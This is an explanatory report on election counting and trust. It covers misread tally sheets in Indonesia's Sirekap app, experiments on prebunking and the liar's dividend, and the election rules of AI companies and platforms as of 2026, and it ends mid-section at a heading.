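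Context helps OCR read words much more than numbers. Oyibo, Louis and Gilbert (2022) found in *iOCR* that ordinary OCR made too many spelling errors to tally ballots, and that a spelling corrector improved it. A corrector can change "Jonse" to "Jones" if the ballot has a candidate called Jones. But 39 and 839 are both valid numbers, so a dictionary can't show which one a poll worker wrote.

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. It converts the picture into a numerical representation and generates a transcription of the whole page, using what it learned in training about how such pages usually look. This can help with messy layouts, but the model may also write a digit that is plausible in context but differs from the one on the sheet. Suppose a sheet shows 173, 32 and a smudge, with a total of 207. The model may write 2 for the smudge because the column then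 adds up. That is usually right, but if the poll worker added wrongly, or someone altered the total, the transcription would hide the discrepancy that officials need to see.

According to *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026), such models can be competitive on some handwriting without extra preparation, but their transcriptions will probably fall short unless someone adapts the models to the material. Tally sheets are demanding because hundreds of thousands of people fill them in, often late at night, and one wrong digit matters.

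### From the photograph to the website

Indonesians vote on paper, and poll workers count the ballots by hand at the polling station. In 2024 there were 823,236 stations for about 204 million voters, or roughly 248 voters each. Officials then add up the totals in meetings at successive levels, from the subdistrict to the national commission, which takes weeks. The KPU introduced Sirekap to let the public see results sooner. According to the ruling of Indonesia's ethics council for election officials, DKPP (2024), and its record of the evidence, the system worked as follows in the presidential race:

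1. Poll workers wrote each candidate's total on a large paper form, using numerals shaped like those on a digital display.
2. One of them photographed the form with a phone registered to the station's staff.
3. The photograph went straight to the KPU's server. Poll workers could not correct the software's reading of it.
4. The public website displayed the photograph and the converted numbers, and added the numbers to the running totals.

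Anindya (2024) reports in *Indonesia rushed out a vote-counting app for this year's election* that the developers trained the software on handwriting samples they had collected and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One poll worker told her that the app was not ready during his training, so his group only read the instructions.

Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, an IT professor who testified for the KPU, attributed Sirekap's errors to varied handwriting, varied phone cameras and folded paper (Constitutional Court, *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues*, 2024). Handwriting varies because, for example, not everyone closes the top of a 4.

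The software also changed how staff corrected the paper forms. Officials normally strike out the wrong figure, write the right one and initial it. Sirekap could not read such corrections, and the commissioners testified that staff therefore used correction fluid on the large form. Correction fluid hides the original figure, which a strike-through leaves legible, so the workaround weakened the paper record.

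### What one wrong digit does

The election supervisory agency, Bawaslu, compared its observers' figures with screenshots of the website for six stations. The candidates are listed in the order Anies Baswedan, Prabowo Subianto and Ganjar Pranowo.

| Station | Votes on paper | Votes on the website | Would a limit of 500 votes per station have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutuo | 6, 39, 1 | 6, 839, 1 | Yes |
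| Sei Mencirim | 47, 167, 29 | 7, 757, 24 | Yes |
| Kotasan | 46, 130, 20 | 46, 830, 20 | Yes |
| Bantur | 17, 136, 46 | 17, 136188, 46 | Yes |
| Pulo Gebang | 108, 74, 16 | 108, 748, 160 | Yes |
| Banda Masen | 173, 32, 2 | 73, 32, 2 | No |

In Hutuo, one extra digit gave Prabowo 800 votes, more than three times the number of voters at an average station. Anindya quotes a campaigner who complained that the app lacked even an automatic check against the number of registered voters. That check would have missed the Banda Masen error, because 107 votes is a believable total. To catch it, the software would have had to compare the sum of the candidates' votes with the number of valid ballots, 207.

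A very small error rate can badly distort the running total. Suppose 1,000 stations each record 110 votes for P, 60 for Q and 30 for R. If each total is written with three digits, the software has to read 9,000 digits. If it reads 8,990 correctly but misreads Q's 060 as 860 at ten stations, Q's total rises from 60,000 to 68,000.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 110,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
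| Displayed total | 110,000 | 68,000 | 30,000 |

The software is 99.9 percent accurate, yet its total for Q is 13 percent higher than the number of votes cast for Q. Anyone looking for fraud also has ten genuine screenshots from the official site, each showing Q with 860 votes at a station with about 250 voters.

Most random misreadings of the hundreds digit make a candidate's total bigger, because with about 248 voters per station that digit should nearly always be 0, 1 or 2. Unintentional errors therefore look like vote inflation. They inflate every candidate's total, but people who saw only the screenshots about Prabowo could not know that. *KPU admits Sirekap app inaccurately reads vote data* (Reliubun, 2024) reports that the site showed 222 votes for Anies instead of 112 at one station in Cianjur.

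### How many stations did Sirekap misread?

The published figures differ by a factor of more than 100.

| Date in 2024 | Source of the count | Stations | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | KPU | 2,325 of 358,775 uploaded (0.65%) | Errors the system had detected |
| 19 February | KPU | 1,223 of 586,646 uploaded (0.2%) | Errors the system had detected |
| 27 February | KPU | 154,541 | Presidential figures that staff had corrected |
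| 2 April | JagaSuara, an observer group | About 19,000 | Errors its monitors found, 16,095 of them still uncorrected |

The first two rows come from Rumah Pemilu's *KPU Acknowledges Mistake in Sirekap Data Conversion* (2024) and a news report republished by APSN (2024). The third comes from VOI's *KPU Has Corrected The Anomaly Data For The 2024 Presidential Election* (2024), and the last from Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS* (2024). Kawal Pemilu, a volunteer group that has used OCR and crowdsourcing to check the forms since 2014, documented 7,681 discrepancies.

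The KPU's 0.2 percent is the least informative of these figures. The commissioners told the ethics council that they could not know about misreadings the system failed to detect. The 154,541 corrections amount to 19 percent of all stations, and a larger share of those that had reported by then.

Marsudi's evidence supports the higher figure. He put the software's accuracy at 99 percent in principle and at most 93 percent in practice, but did not specify whether this applied to digits, totals or forms. If the software had a 93 percent chance of reading each candidate's total correctly, its chance of reading all three correctly was 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93, or about 80 percent, and one form in five would have contained an error. A modest trial could have revealed a failure on that scale beforehand.

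### The commission's response and the paper result

On 13 February, the day before the vote, Bawaslu asked the KPU about mismatches between photographs and converted numbers. On 17 February it recommended that the KPU stop showing the numbers, keep uploading the photographs, and tell the public that the paper tally was authoritative. The KPU kept showing the numbers and assigned 500 staff, in three waves, to correct them.

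Corrections raised further suspicion because they made totals fall as well as rise. The count for PPP, an established party, dropped by 20,215 votes between 27 February and 1 March, according to Kompas' *PPP votes down, PSI up, KPU* (2024). On 1 March, PSI, a smaller party, gained 19,000 votes from 110 stations in two hours, an average of 173 per station. A PPP leader publicised the jump, and the KPU replied that people should wait for the official tally because Sirekap was not a reference.

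On the evening of 5 March, two weeks before the official result was due, the KPU removed the chart of running totals from the website, leaving only the photographs. The faulty count had been on display for three weeks. Experts warned that removing it could also reduce trust, since only representatives of the candidates and parties could attend the manual tabulation, The Jakarta Post reported in *Presidential campaign teams allege foul play in Sirekap tech chaos* (2024).

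Prabowo won by a landslide, and in law none of this affected the result, which comes from the paper forms and the tabulation meetings. If Sirekap and a subdistrict's paper form differ, officials correct Sirekap. Marsudi told the court that the vote count would have been the same without the app.

The camps of Anies and Ganjar nevertheless accused the KPU of engineering Sirekap to favour Prabowo, according to The Jakarta Post's *KPU insists on using Sirekap* (2024). One of their witnesses had built a program that archived each station's figures from the site, including earlier versions. JagaSuara found no pattern that favoured any contestant. On 22 April the Constitutional Court rejected the lawsuits for lack of evidence of fraud, but said an independent body should audit the app before anyone used it again.

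In August the ethics council formally warned six commissioners. It ruled that they should have ensured the data were accurate and let poll workers correct the presidential figures, as they could in other races. The commissioners had argued that blocking edits preserved the original numbers. They had reason to worry that a dishonest poll worker could type a false total. But anyone could have caught such a change by comparing the number with the photograph displayed beside it, and the ban also stopped honest staff from correcting obvious mistakes.

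This kind of failure also happened without AI in 2019, when staff typed the totals by hand. The site showed 41 votes for Prabowo at a station where the form recorded 141, and people accused the commission of cheating then too, according to The Jakarta Post's *KPU says human error caused inconsistent vote recap data* (2019). The KPU promised a more accurate Sirekap for the regional elections of late 2024.

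### Signatures and write-in votes in the United States

American offices have less reason to read handwritten totals, because scanners print theirs. Handwriting matters at two other points near the count.

Comparing the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with one on file is the most common way to check that the ballot came from the right voter, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025). People do most of these comparisons, but companies sell software for the task. One of them, Parascript, argues in *SignatureXpert.AI* that human reviewers often lack training and face accusations of political bias.

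An error in checking envelope signatures is more serious than a misread tally sheet. Officials can correct a wrong total by going back to the paper, but a recount will not include a ballot they rejected because of its envelope. Some states let voters "cure" a missing or mismatched signature, which protects them if the office contacts them in time. An office can also let software approve signatures but never reject them, and send every doubtful one to a person. A software error could then let through a ballot that should have been flagged, but could not by itself cause a genuine voter's ballot to be rejected.

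Another option is to avoid the comparison. In November 2026, Arizona voters who returned a postal ballot in person on election day could show identification instead. *Did a new voting option help speed up election results in Arizona?* (Hupka, 2026) reports that more than 75,000 did so, about a quarter of those who dropped off ballots that day. Election officials disagreed about whether it made the count faster.

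Staff also have to read handwriting on write-in votes. Walker (2026) reports in *What do James Bond, Peter Griffin, and a ham sandwich have in common?* that voters used the write-in space thousands of times in 2026, sometimes for fictional characters, and that this adds to the workload, especially in Pennsylvania. A vision-language model could sort the names quickly, but it might also turn an unclear name into that of a well-known candidate. A person should decide what the voter meant, because that is a legal judgement.

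### What protects the result

The paper original is the most important protection, because without it nobody could have shown that Hutuo cast 39 votes for Prabowo and not 839. It protects the result only if officials can account for where it has been, which is the subject of Verified Voting's *The Election Chain of Custody Blueprint*.

Arithmetic checks are easy to run. Software can reject a polling station's results if the total exceeds its number of voters or the candidates' votes do not add up to its valid ballots. These checks would have stopped all six errors in the table. They work less well with a vision-language model that sees the whole page, because it may supply wrong digits that add up. It is safer to give the model one box at a time, without the total, and let an ordinary program do the sum.

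Audits find the errors that pass those checks. In a manual audit, people compare a random sample of the paper records with the machine's figures. For Sirekap, 300 randomly chosen stations would have been enough to reveal the scale of the problem. If 0.65 percent of stations had wrong figures, the sample should contain about two of them, and if 19 percent did, about 56. A few people could compare 300 photographs with 300 rows of numbers in an afternoon. Checking whether the tally sheets themselves are right requires recounting the ballots at the sampled stations.

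The remaining safeguard is human review before publication, which Marsudi also recommended to the court. By the afternoon after the vote, 358,775 stations had uploaded their presidential forms. If each comparison took 30 seconds, the KPU's 500 staff could have checked them all in about six hours. To limit the delay, which is the usual objection to review, the KPU could have published each photograph at once and added the number when someone had confirmed it. Poll workers could have done the same check even sooner, at the station, with the paper in front of them.

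## Do false claims about results change what people believe?

In Indonesia the losing candidates presented Sirekap's wrong totals as evidence of fraud, and in 2020 Trump's supporters did the same with the late shift toward Biden. Neither episode shows how many voters changed their minds, because people who already distrust a count are the most likely to look for evidence against it. Researchers avoid this problem with experiments, in which they randomly choose who sees a claim or an explanation and compare the groups' answers.

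### A slow count lowers trust without any false claim

*Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* (Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2023 survey of nearly 10,000 Americans about the 2022 race for governor of Arizona. A randomly chosen group first watched a 40-second video in which Arizona's secretary of state explained why an accurate count takes time. Everyone then read that the Democrat had won, and some participants, also chosen at random, read that news organisations had not called the race until six days after election day. The table shows the percentage in each group who then said they trusted Arizona's election results "a lot" or "some".

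| | Not told of the delay | Told of the delay | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7 | 60.2 | −6.5 |
| Video first | 69.1 | 64.1 | −5.0 |
| Effect of the video | +2.4 | +3.9 | |

The sentence about the delay was true and did not mention fraud, yet it led about one in ten people who would otherwise have trusted Arizona not to. Trust fell by 9.6 points among Republicans and 3.6 among Democrats. Lockhart and colleagues suggested that people may explain an unexpected delay with fraud stories they already know, and the party difference fits that idea.

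The abstract states that the video "more than makes up" for the lost trust, but the table does not support this. People who saw the video and learned of the delay were still 2.6 points less trusting than people who had seen neither. "Inoculates" is also too strong, because it implies that the delay reduced trust clearly less among viewers than among other people. The delay lowered trust by 5.0 points among viewers and 6.5 points among others, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference between the two. The video raised trust in general, including among people who heard nothing about a delay.

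The video raised trust most among Republicans, by 7.5 points. Katie Hobbs, the Democrat who won the race, ran the office that made the video at the time, so an official explanation can work even when its source has an interest in the result.

The experiment tested a mild version of the problem. Participants learned about a race that had ended months earlier, usually in a state where they did not live, and Lockhart and colleagues varied only the length of the count. In the worked example, A's supporters would see a 96,000-vote lead turn into a defeat, which is harder to accept than a delay.

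### Can a language model write the explanation?

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested prebunking articles written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. In August of that year they assigned each of 4,293 registered voters to one of five false claims: widespread voter fraud, corrupt voter rolls, hacking, faulty voting machines, or fraudulent changes to the totals after election day. The experiment had four steps:

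1. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they believed the claim and how confident they were in the national vote count.
2. One group read Claude's article against the claim. The control group read an article, also by Claude, about remote work and city planning.
3. Everyone read an article from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that supported the claim.
4. Participants answered the questions again, and 3,520 of them did so a second time about a week later.

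Belief in the claim rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, in the group that had read the prebunking article. The difference of about half a point had shrunk a week later but was still statistically significant. Confidence in the national count fell in both groups, but by 0.19 points less among those who had read the article. That benefit had disappeared after a week.

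The prebunking effect of half a point was about one-ninth of the gap between the parties. Before reading anything, Republicans in the control group rated their belief at 7.26 on average and Democrats at 2.60. The Breitbart article raised belief by 0.70 points among Democrats and 0.25 among Republicans. A single article can therefore persuade people who start out sceptical of fraud claims, but few Democrats would have come across it on Breitbart.

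#### The late-shift claim

The prebunking had no effect on the claim closest to election night. The headline of the Breitbart article for that claim called a "120K Straight Vote Dump for Biden" impossible. In the control group, belief in the claim fell slightly after people read the article, from 5.21 to 5.07. Linegar and colleagues conclude that this claim needed no prebunking because it was unconvincing.

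A less reassuring explanation is that the article may have had little effect because four years of similar stories had already persuaded the people who could be persuaded. Belief in the late-shift claim started higher than the average for all five claims. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, since each group for this claim had only about 430 people. It is therefore poor evidence that voters would dismiss a new accusation about a lead that disappeared overnight.

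#### Speed and checking

The appeal of using a model is speed, since Claude can write in seconds what takes a person hours. But it can't answer a rumour until someone gives it one, and by then people have seen the rumour. In the experiment, the researchers controlled the order in which participants saw the rumour and the response. The late shift is an exception, because officials know months ahead that it may happen and can explain it in advance.

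Linegar and colleagues report that articles Claude wrote without human help worked as well as those it wrote with help. The researchers had edited the instructions with only one of the five claims, voter fraud, in mind, so the comparison is between different claims, each with a fifth of the sample. This finding does not justify publishing the articles unread. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots made factual errors even while rejecting false claims, and an election office that published such an error during a count would give its critics a real mistake to point to. Claude's articles also relied on facts from a CISA page about election rumours, and that page is no longer online.

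### Warning people may weaken the explanation

Prebunking usually combines a warning that false claims are coming with an explanation of why they are false. The political scientists John Carey and Brendan Nyhan, with three colleagues, tested this combination before the 2022 US midterms and after Brazil's presidential election that year. *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections*, from Notre Dame's Lucy Institute, reports that they then ran another US study to see whether the warning helps.

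The drop in false beliefs does not seem to come from warning people that someone may mislead them. Scientific American reported that belief in false statements was 19.5 percent in the control group, 12.3 percent among people who received the warning, and 10.6 percent among those who received only a simple explanation. One of the researchers told the Lucy Institute that in a polarised setting, such a warning can make people more sceptical of the message itself. Nyhan credits the new facts people learn about how officials secure elections, according to Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025).

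The lesson for news organisations is to explain how staff check postal ballots and why those ballots come late, and to spend less time warning the audience about lies. The 1.7-point difference between the two versions is a weak basis for dropping warnings altogether, but it gives no reason to lead with them.

### Calling real evidence fake

Once voters know that AI can imitate a voice, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. The resulting gain in support is usually called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) proposed in *The Liar's Dividend* that the denial could produce this gain either by making people unsure what is true or by rallying the politician's core supporters against opponents.

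In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, politicians who falsely called a scandal "fake news" kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, and the tactic worked on voters of different parties, according to Williamson in *Brief 85*. It worked less well when there was video of the wrongdoing. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support* reports that fact-checking eliminated the gain in one of the experiments.

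A vote count gives candidates opportunities to use this tactic. In January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, in a recorded phone call, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. A candidate in that position now could say that AI had made the recording. Fact-checking, the remedy that worked in the experiment, would be the slowest to arrive on election night because fact-checkers would need time to establish that the recording was genuine. Chatbots would be little help, since they struggle to verify even genuine news photographs.

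The experiments measured support for a politician after a scandal, and a denial may not change belief in an election result by the same amount. They also came before the video generators Veo 3 and Sora 2. If voters now expect video to be fake, false denials of real video may work better than they did in the experiments.

#### Deepfakes compared with plain text

Video is harder to deny than a written report, which suggests that people give it more weight, and they might do the same with a convincing fake. But text alone can also persuade people. The Breitbart articles raised belief by 0.43 points on average and by a full point for the claim about voter rolls. Neither Linegar and colleagues nor Schiff and colleagues compared a fabricated video of ballot fraud with the same accusation in writing, so their results do not show how much the video would add.

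Growing distrust of video would also make a fake clip of destroyed ballots less persuasive, but it would make a county's genuine footage of its counting room easier to dismiss. A campaign that tells voters to doubt what they see could have both effects.

### When a leader accepts the result

None of these experiments had a candidate claim victory during a count. Lockhart and colleagues left out politicians' statements to measure the effect of delay alone. The 2026 midterms offer a rough comparison with 2020, because this time the president did not begin by claiming to have won.

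Democrats won the midterms by wide margins. On 4 November, *Democrats won big in the midterms* (Parks, 2026) reported that Trump seemed to be accepting the losses after ten years of alleging widespread fraud. But on 9 November he posted unsubstantiated fraud claims, though with less energy than in 2020, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s limp midterm fraud whine roasted as critics spot a telling sign* (2026). By 24 November he had "broadly appeared to accept the results", according to a Wired article quoted in Political Wire's *Election Deniers Despair* (2026).

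Most other Republican politicians did not contest the results. News From The States (2026), in *Election denialism losing steam*, reports that a county official in Arizona told fellow Republicans the day after the election that election denial had to stop. *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims* (Klawans, 2026) cites a Trump adviser who called the Democratic win essentially "too big to rig". David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation and Research, doubted that the margin made much difference to people who profit from election conspiracy theories. If he is right, Trump's early acceptance may have mattered more. Because the wide margins and Trump's acceptance occurred in the same election, we can't tell from that election alone which of them led Republicans not to contest the results.

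#### What voters believed

Republican voters were more suspicious than their politicians. In *Election Integrity*, a Rasmussen Reports poll of 1,044 likely voters from 10 to 12 November, 36 percent thought it likely that cheating had affected the outcome and 53 percent did not. Among Republicans, 62 percent thought it likely, according to Rasley's *Most Republican Voters, For Good Reasons, Are Not Buying Midterm Results*, which endorses their suspicion and appeared on a conservative site. *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (Parks, 2026) reports polling in which fewer than half of Republicans called the midterms "free and fair".

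The States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, published on 2 December, provides the best evidence of change because the same 1,222 Americans answered it twice, from 26 to 30 October and from 7 to 16 November.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All: completely or fairly confident that elections are free, fair and secure | 47% | 54% |
| Democrats: the same | 56% | 73% |
| Republicans: only slightly or not at all confident | 34% | 39% |
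| All: confident that their own vote counts as intended | 74% | 80% |

People trust elections more after their own side wins, which researchers call the winner effect. It raised confidence among Republicans after Trump's victory in 2024. In an October poll before the 2026 election, 55 percent of Democratic voters were confident that officials would count votes accurately, down from 75 percent in 2022, according to AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026). One Democrat told the AP that he feared Republicans might seize ballots. The 22 percent of Democrats who told Rasmussen Reports that cheating had probably affected the outcome may have had similar worries, since the summary of the question does not specify whose cheating.

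The amount of doubt that polls find also depends on the question. *NEW POLL* (Raderstorf and Kaplan, 2026), an article in an advocacy newsletter, concluded from a YouGov poll of 806 voters that Trump had failed to convince even a plurality of Republicans that the election would be fraudulent. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* (2026) reports that in another YouGov poll a few days later, two-thirds of Republicans expected enough voter fraud to determine control of Congress. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a week. Many people who tell a pollster that fraud is likely will do nothing about it, so these percentages don't measure how many people would dispute a result.

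### Does the supply of fakes matter?

Kapoor and Narayanan, who studied the 78 deepfakes of 2024, argue that demand drives political misinformation and that making fakes cheaper changes little. Polls support this view: two-thirds of Republicans expected decisive fraud before officials had published any results, so fakes about the count could not have caused that belief. Roughly the same share suspected cheating afterwards, even though Trump had at first accepted the outcome.

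News of a slow count can do more damage than a fake because it reaches more people. Suppose a state has five million voters and the news reaches four million of them. If it lowers trust among them by 6.5 percentage points, as in Arizona, 260,000 people stop trusting the result. A fake that reached 200,000 people could not do as much damage even if it convinced all of them.

The opposing view is that AI matters most in the hours before a race call, when nobody can yet say who has won. Its supporters point to realism, speed and the answers chatbots give. The evidence for the realism argument is thin, since plain articles already persuade people and the false stories of 2020 relied mainly on real incidents and data.

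The argument about speed is stronger. A false belief that lasts only a few days can cover the whole period in which candidates decide whether to concede and crowds gather outside counting centres. Arizona's race for governor, for example, was called in six days. This matters even if the damage from a single article fades, as the benefit of prebunking for confidence in the count did within a week. Speed also helps the people who answer the rumours, as Claude's articles showed, although the rumours have already reached the same audience.

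Chatbots could strengthen or weaken belief in false claims about results. In the tests described earlier, they usually rejected false written claims but failed to recognise most fake videos without a watermark. Linegar and colleagues propose using chatbots to deliver prebunking, but their participants read articles and did not question a chatbot. These experiments do not show how far people trust what a chatbot tells them about an election result, or whether they believe a fake more when a chatbot confirms it.

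Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A fake that reaches a few thousand people hardly changes average opinion in a state, but the few who believe they have watched an official destroy ballots may threaten that official. A candidate may also see the fake. In 2020 the claim about deleted votes passed from an anonymous user to the president. Leaders choose from false claims that others have made, so the supply of those claims and the influence of leaders are parts of the same process. AI would be useful to a leader who wants to dispute a close race, but it is of little use to one who has already accepted defeat, as Trump initially did in 2026.

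The sceptics appear to be right about public opinion as a whole, but the other side has a plausible case about close, slow counts. The midterms barely tested that case, because a year of wide Democratic victories should pass without a major dispute whether fakes never matter or matter only in close races. Westchester County, with its contested House seat and delayed count, came closest to those conditions, and false accusations spread there without a fake image.

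## What do AI companies, platforms and laws do while votes are counted?

The accusations about Westchester County's scanners on 3 November 2026 were short written posts about a real fault. Companies and lawmakers wrote most of their election rules to address other problems, mainly deepfakes of candidates and false information about how to vote. Between the close of polls and certification, the damaging claims are that someone has already won, that a total is fraudulent, or that officials stopped or changed the count. A rule helps during this period only if it covers such claims and still applies after voting ends.

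Meta, YouTube and TikTok's rules against false information about how to vote still have one use after polls close. They would prohibit a message falsely telling voters that the deadline for fixing a signature problem on a postal ballot had passed.

### AI companies' rules in November 2026

In 2024 the largest companies kept their chatbots from reporting results. Google limited how Gemini answered election questions and applied similar limits to the AI summaries in its search engine, while ChatGPT sent people to news sites. Both companies had dropped this approach by the 2026 midterms. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, announced that Google would show the AP's results in Search, its two AI search features and the Gemini app. ChatGPT also had the AP's vote counts.

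| Company | Questions about results | Images of election interference | Provenance marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AP vote counts after polls close | Cartoon-style pictures only | SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata |
| Google | AP results in Search and Gemini | Extra limits, not described in detail | SynthID, with support for C2PA |
| Anthropic | Web search | Claude does not make images | Not applicable |
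| Microsoft | No 2026 statement by June | No 2026 statement by June | C2PA metadata, according to a 2024 letter |
| Meta | No published election rule for Meta AI by June | No published election rule for Meta AI by June | C2PA, used to label posts |
| xAI | No clear election policy by June | No clear election policy by June | No clear election policy by June |

The June entries come from *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026), which compared the companies' public statements. Companies may have added rules later without announcing them.

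Neither OpenAI's plan nor Google's requires its chatbot to wait for a race call before naming a winner. OpenAI correctly states that election officials remain the authority on certified results, but certification comes weeks after most people ask who won.

Claude relies on web search for anything that happened after its training. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of more than 600 questions about the midterms, in which two Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time. If those rates held on election night, Claude would answer 5 to 8 percent of questions from training data that predated the vote. The test questions concerned candidates, dates and key races before the election, so Claude might search more or less often when asked who won. Anthropic does not list results among the subjects that trigger Claude's election banner.

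Anthropic also tested the two models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests, and they responded appropriately 100 and 99.8 percent of the time. These figures measure whether Claude refuses to help someone trying to deceive people, not whether it misreads a partial count for an honest user.

### Cartoons in place of refusals

Michigan Public (2024) found that ChatGPT refused to draw someone stuffing a ballot drop box. In October 2026 OpenAI changed its approach, and ChatGPT now responds with cartoon-style illustrations when users request pictures of election interference or pictures that might discourage voting. OpenAI reasons that nobody will mistake a cartoon for documentary evidence, and that people can still make satire and commentary. Its ban on election interference also applies to the cartoons.

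The approach works better for fabricated scenes, such as a worker shredding ballots, than for false documents. A network's results board is already a flat graphic, so a version with the wrong winner does not need to look like a photograph. OpenAI has not explained whether a request for a results graphic counts as a request to depict interference. A forger can also ask another company's tool to make the cartoon realistic.

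Other companies' limits differ widely. The Tow Center asked six image and video generators to place 15 public figures at a protest, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Grok accepted anything, Sora was highly restrictive, and ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half the figures. The test covered famous people, whereas a fake about a vote count is more likely to show an unknown poll worker.

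### What a provenance mark can prove

C2PA, an industry standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to a file. It works as follows:

1. The AI tool writes a short record of how it made the picture.
2. It calculates a code from the picture's contents, which changes if anyone alters the picture.
3. It signs the record and the code with a secret key that only the company holds.
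4. A checking program recalculates the code and verifies the signature. If either fails to match, someone has changed the file or the record.

The record is stored as metadata alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. Google's SynthID adds an invisible pattern to the picture itself that software can detect. OpenAI says it uses both because the pattern can survive screenshots and the metadata carries more information.

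OpenAI admits that these marks are not a complete solution. Its public checking tool recognises only pictures from its own products, and it warns in its FAQ that the marks can be removed, Bernard notes. A picture with no detected mark could therefore be a genuine photograph, a fake from another company's generator, or an OpenAI fake whose mark has been removed. Suppose 50 of 100 suspicious pictures are fake and the tool finds marks on 20 of the fakes. Of the remaining 80 pictures, 30 are fake.

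Even a perfect detector would show only how a file was made. The 2020 fraud story relied on genuine screenshots and photographs with false explanations, and a checker would rightly have found no sign of AI in them. Someone could then cite that finding to support the false explanations. Marks that show a file's origin may be more useful to the people being accused. For example, an election office could sign its own footage of the counting room, making it harder to dismiss as AI-made.

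Platforms use the marks to label posts. Meta (2026) adds an "AI info" label when it detects them and requires people to disclose realistic AI video and audio in ordinary posts. The disclosure rule does not mention still pictures, so it would not have covered the image of a blue-haired Californian with a stack of ballots. YouTube requires creators to disclose AI content and has begun to label some videos automatically.

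An AI label may also mislead people. In experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. An election office that labelled an AI illustration in a correct explanation of a late shift in the vote count might therefore lose some of its audience's trust.

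Most of these commitments go back to an accord that about 20 technology companies signed in February 2024. It covered AI fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about when, where and how to vote. It did not cover written claims that someone had won. In its evaluation of the accord, the Brennan Center (2025) credited Adobe with attaching C2PA records to images from its generator, but marked three other areas of the company's progress report "Not addressed".

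### Premature victory claims, from 2020 to 2026

Platforms had their strictest rules on victory claims in 2020. Twitter, now X, said that October that it would label a claim of victory unless state officials had announced the result or at least two national news outlets had made independent race calls. Facebook put a box at the top of its apps showing whether major media had declared a winner, and added information to posts that claimed victory early, according to Techyes (2020). Facebook also stopped all US political advertising when the polls closed, without setting an end date, Fortune (2020) reported. Google paused political ads too, and on 9 December YouTube began removing new videos that falsely claimed fraud had changed the outcome.

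Twitter's test would be weaker today, now that the big networks share the AP's count.

Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* records that companies later withdrew many of these rules. Twitter stopped removing false claims about the 2020 result in January 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company that October. Meta began allowing ads that called the 2020 election stolen, and in June 2023 YouTube allowed the same claim in videos. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking in the United States.

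| Platform | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Results box and labels on early victory claims. All political ads paused after polls closed | Ban on new political ads extended a few days past the close of polls | User-written notes. Early victory claims banned in ads. New political ads blocked in the final week |
| YouTube | Political ads paused after polls closed. False outcome claims removed from December | Election ads paused after polls closed. False claims about 2020 allowed | Rules on how, when and where to vote. AI labels |
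| X (Twitter) | Labels on early victory claims, and limits on sharing some posts | User-written notes | User-written notes |
| TikTok | Early victory claims kept out of recommendations | False final results banned. Unverified outcome claims kept out of recommendations | More monitoring of misleading AI content. Guidelines updated in 2025 |

Meta's remaining rule, in *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, bans "premature claims of election victory" only in advertisements, in the United States, Brazil, India, Israel, Mexico and Britain. In the worked example, candidate A could not buy a Facebook ad announcing a win with 700,000 ballots counted, but Meta's 2026 election plan contains no rule against announcing it in an ordinary post. The same gap existed in 2024, when Meta would not confirm how its rules applied to Trump's posts, according to Techweez (2024).

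Meta blocks new political ads in the final week of a campaign because opponents may not have time to answer new claims. That reason is at least as strong after the polls close, but Meta's 2026 plan describes the block only for the final week.

Advertising rules also depend on screening. Before the 2022 midterms, the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted test advertisements to Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Some contained false claims about how officials count votes. The researchers withdrew the ads before anyone saw them. According to Fortune (2022), TikTok caught the fewest, although it bans all political advertising.

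TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity*, an older version of its guidelines, came closest to addressing partial counts. It banned false claims about a final result and kept unverified claims about the outcome out of the feed that recommends videos. A candidate's followers could still see an early claim of victory, but TikTok would not recommend it to other users. *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company, now under US-based ownership, promises an election control centre and more monitoring of influence operations and misleading AI content. These promises are hard to assess without figures on what the staff removed.

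A 2024 copy of Google's *Elections misinformation policies* for YouTube banned false claims that fraud had changed the result of Germany's parliamentary elections. YouTube had already dropped this rule for the 2020 American election. The policies also banned telling viewers to hack government websites to delay results.

### What labels and user-written notes achieved

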